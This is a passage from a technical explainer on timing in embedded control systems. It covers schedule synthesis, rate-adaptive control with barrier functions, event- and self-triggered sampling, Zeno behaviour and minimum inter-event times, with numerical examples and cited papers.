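Each verification took no more than 2 seconds. Finding a schedule was modelled as a game in which the scheduler decides when to take readings, start calculations and apply inputs, and an opponent decides how long each calculation takes. The scheduler wins if both contracts always hold and the two controllers never need the processor at the same time. A software tool found a winning strategy in 1.4 seconds. In a second example, three controllers with tighter contracts needed two processors.

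Without delay, the first controller's system remains stable when the sampling interval varies, even if the intervals are almost as long as the longest stable constant period. *A looped-functional approach for robust stability analysis of linear impulsive systems* (2012) gives that period as 1.7294 s and proves stability for intervals that vary arbitrarily between 0.00001 and 1.7239 s. The contract's limit of 0.85 s is much shorter, but it also allows for delays of up to 0.35 s and need not be the longest possible.

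Engineers can also compute the timing limits. *Verification and Synthesis of Timing Contracts for Embedded Controllers* uses a model of the system and its controller to derive contracts that guarantee stability. Gaukler's *Safety Verification of Real-Time Control Systems with Flexible Timing* presents methods that find a tolerance band for timing deviations and allow a different timing uncertainty for each sensor and actuator.

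### Adapting the period to the danger

A controller with a fixed period must sample fast enough for the most dangerous situation, even when it is far from any danger. Domenighini, Pazzaglia and colleagues, in *Resource-Aware Rate-Adaptive Control*, let the controller choose its next period together with its next input. If h is the barrier function and τₖ the chosen period, the next reading must satisfy

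h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ e^{−γτₖ}·h(xₖ).

With a decay rate of γ = 7 per second, h must keep at least 35% of its value over a period of 0.15 s, but only 6% over 0.4 s. Short periods use more processor time, so the controller selects them only when the benefit is large enough. Near an obstacle, a short period lets the controller correct course sooner.

In one simulation, three robots shared a processor and had to avoid obstacles. Each calculation took 0.05 s. Before choosing a period, a controller checked the others' planned calculations and found the shortest period that would not make any of them miss a deadline. This minimum was 0.05 s at best and 0.15 s when all three robots needed frequent updates. The longest allowed period was 0.4 s.

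| Period | Average processor use | Control energy, first robot | Time until all robots had passed their obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 60% | 2.11 | 6.1 s |
| Fixed at 0.25 s | 60% | 2.24 | 6.6 s |
| Fixed at 0.15 s | 100% | 1.73 | 7.4 s |

With a fixed period of 0.4 s, the controller found no admissible input near the obstacles, and 0.05 s would have overloaded the processor.

The robots reached their obstacles at different times, which suits this method. If all three had arrived at once, none could have relied on a period below 0.15 s, and the controller might have found no admissible input. For such cases, Domenighini and colleagues suggest relaxing the barrier condition and penalizing the relaxation, which gives up the guarantee. Their condition also applies only at the sampling times, so a violation between samples could go unnoticed, and the longest periods leave the most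 time for one.

### Taking a reading only when necessary

Event-triggered control does not use a list of allowed periods. It monitors the state continuously and updates the input only when the state meets some condition. Self-triggered control needs no continuous monitoring, because at each reading the controller uses its model to calculate when to take the next one. Fiter and colleagues also describe a compromise, periodic event-triggered control, which checks the condition at regular times.

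A simple condition for taking a new reading is that the state has moved by a distance c since the last one. In the two-car example with w̄ = 1 m/s, no coordinate can change faster than 6 per second. If c = 0.6, readings are at least 0.1 s apart, and the held input stays within 0.3 m/s² of what the continuous controller would apply. A fixed period of 0.1 s gives the same bound. But when both cars travel at about 20 m/s and the follower isn't accelerating, the gap changes by at most 1 m/s, so the next reading can wait at least 0.6 s. A self-triggered controller would schedule it after 0.6 s, because the schedule has to be safe under the worst disturbance. An event-triggered controller could wait longer if the leader kept its speed.

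Some other conditions have no minimum time between readings. Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall and approaches it at 1 m/s. At each reading, its controller schedules the next one after half the time the robot would need to reach the wall. If the robot keeps going, the intervals are 0.5 s, 0.25 s, 0.125 s and so on, and infinitely many readings would be needed within one second. Control theorists call this Zeno behaviour, after Zeno's paradoxes of motion.

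A real processor needs a minimum time between readings, and ruling out Zeno behaviour doesn't guarantee one. Intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … seconds add up to infinity, so the readings never pile up at one moment, but the intervals eventually become too short for any computer. *Observer-Based Event-Triggered Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2026) notes that its theorem excludes Zeno behaviour but doesn't limit how short the intervals may become. *Event-Triggered Gain Scheduling of 2 x 2 Linear Hyperbolic PDEs* (2026) proves that its controller has a positive minimum time between events that doesn't depend on the starting state.

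One way to ensure a minimum time between events is to leave a gap between the value of a monitored quantity right after one event and the value that triggers the next. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* does this for updates of a learned model. Each update brings the quantity down to a safe level, and the next update occurs only when the quantity has risen to a slightly higher threshold. Because the quantity can rise only at a limited speed, reaching the threshold takes some minimum time, and a larger gap makes that time longer.

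A disturbance can eliminate the minimum time between readings. The earlier rule triggers a new reading when the hold error reaches a fraction of the current state, so the threshold is zero at the target and even a tiny disturbance there triggers a reading. Adding a constant c to the threshold restores a minimum time of c/(M + w̄), but the controller's margin then has to cover the error that c allows.

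A delay before a new input takes effect uses up the same margin as holding the input between readings. In *Digital Self Triggered Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2011), a single parameter divides this margin between the two, so allowing longer intervals between readings reduces the delay the system can tolerate, and vice versa.
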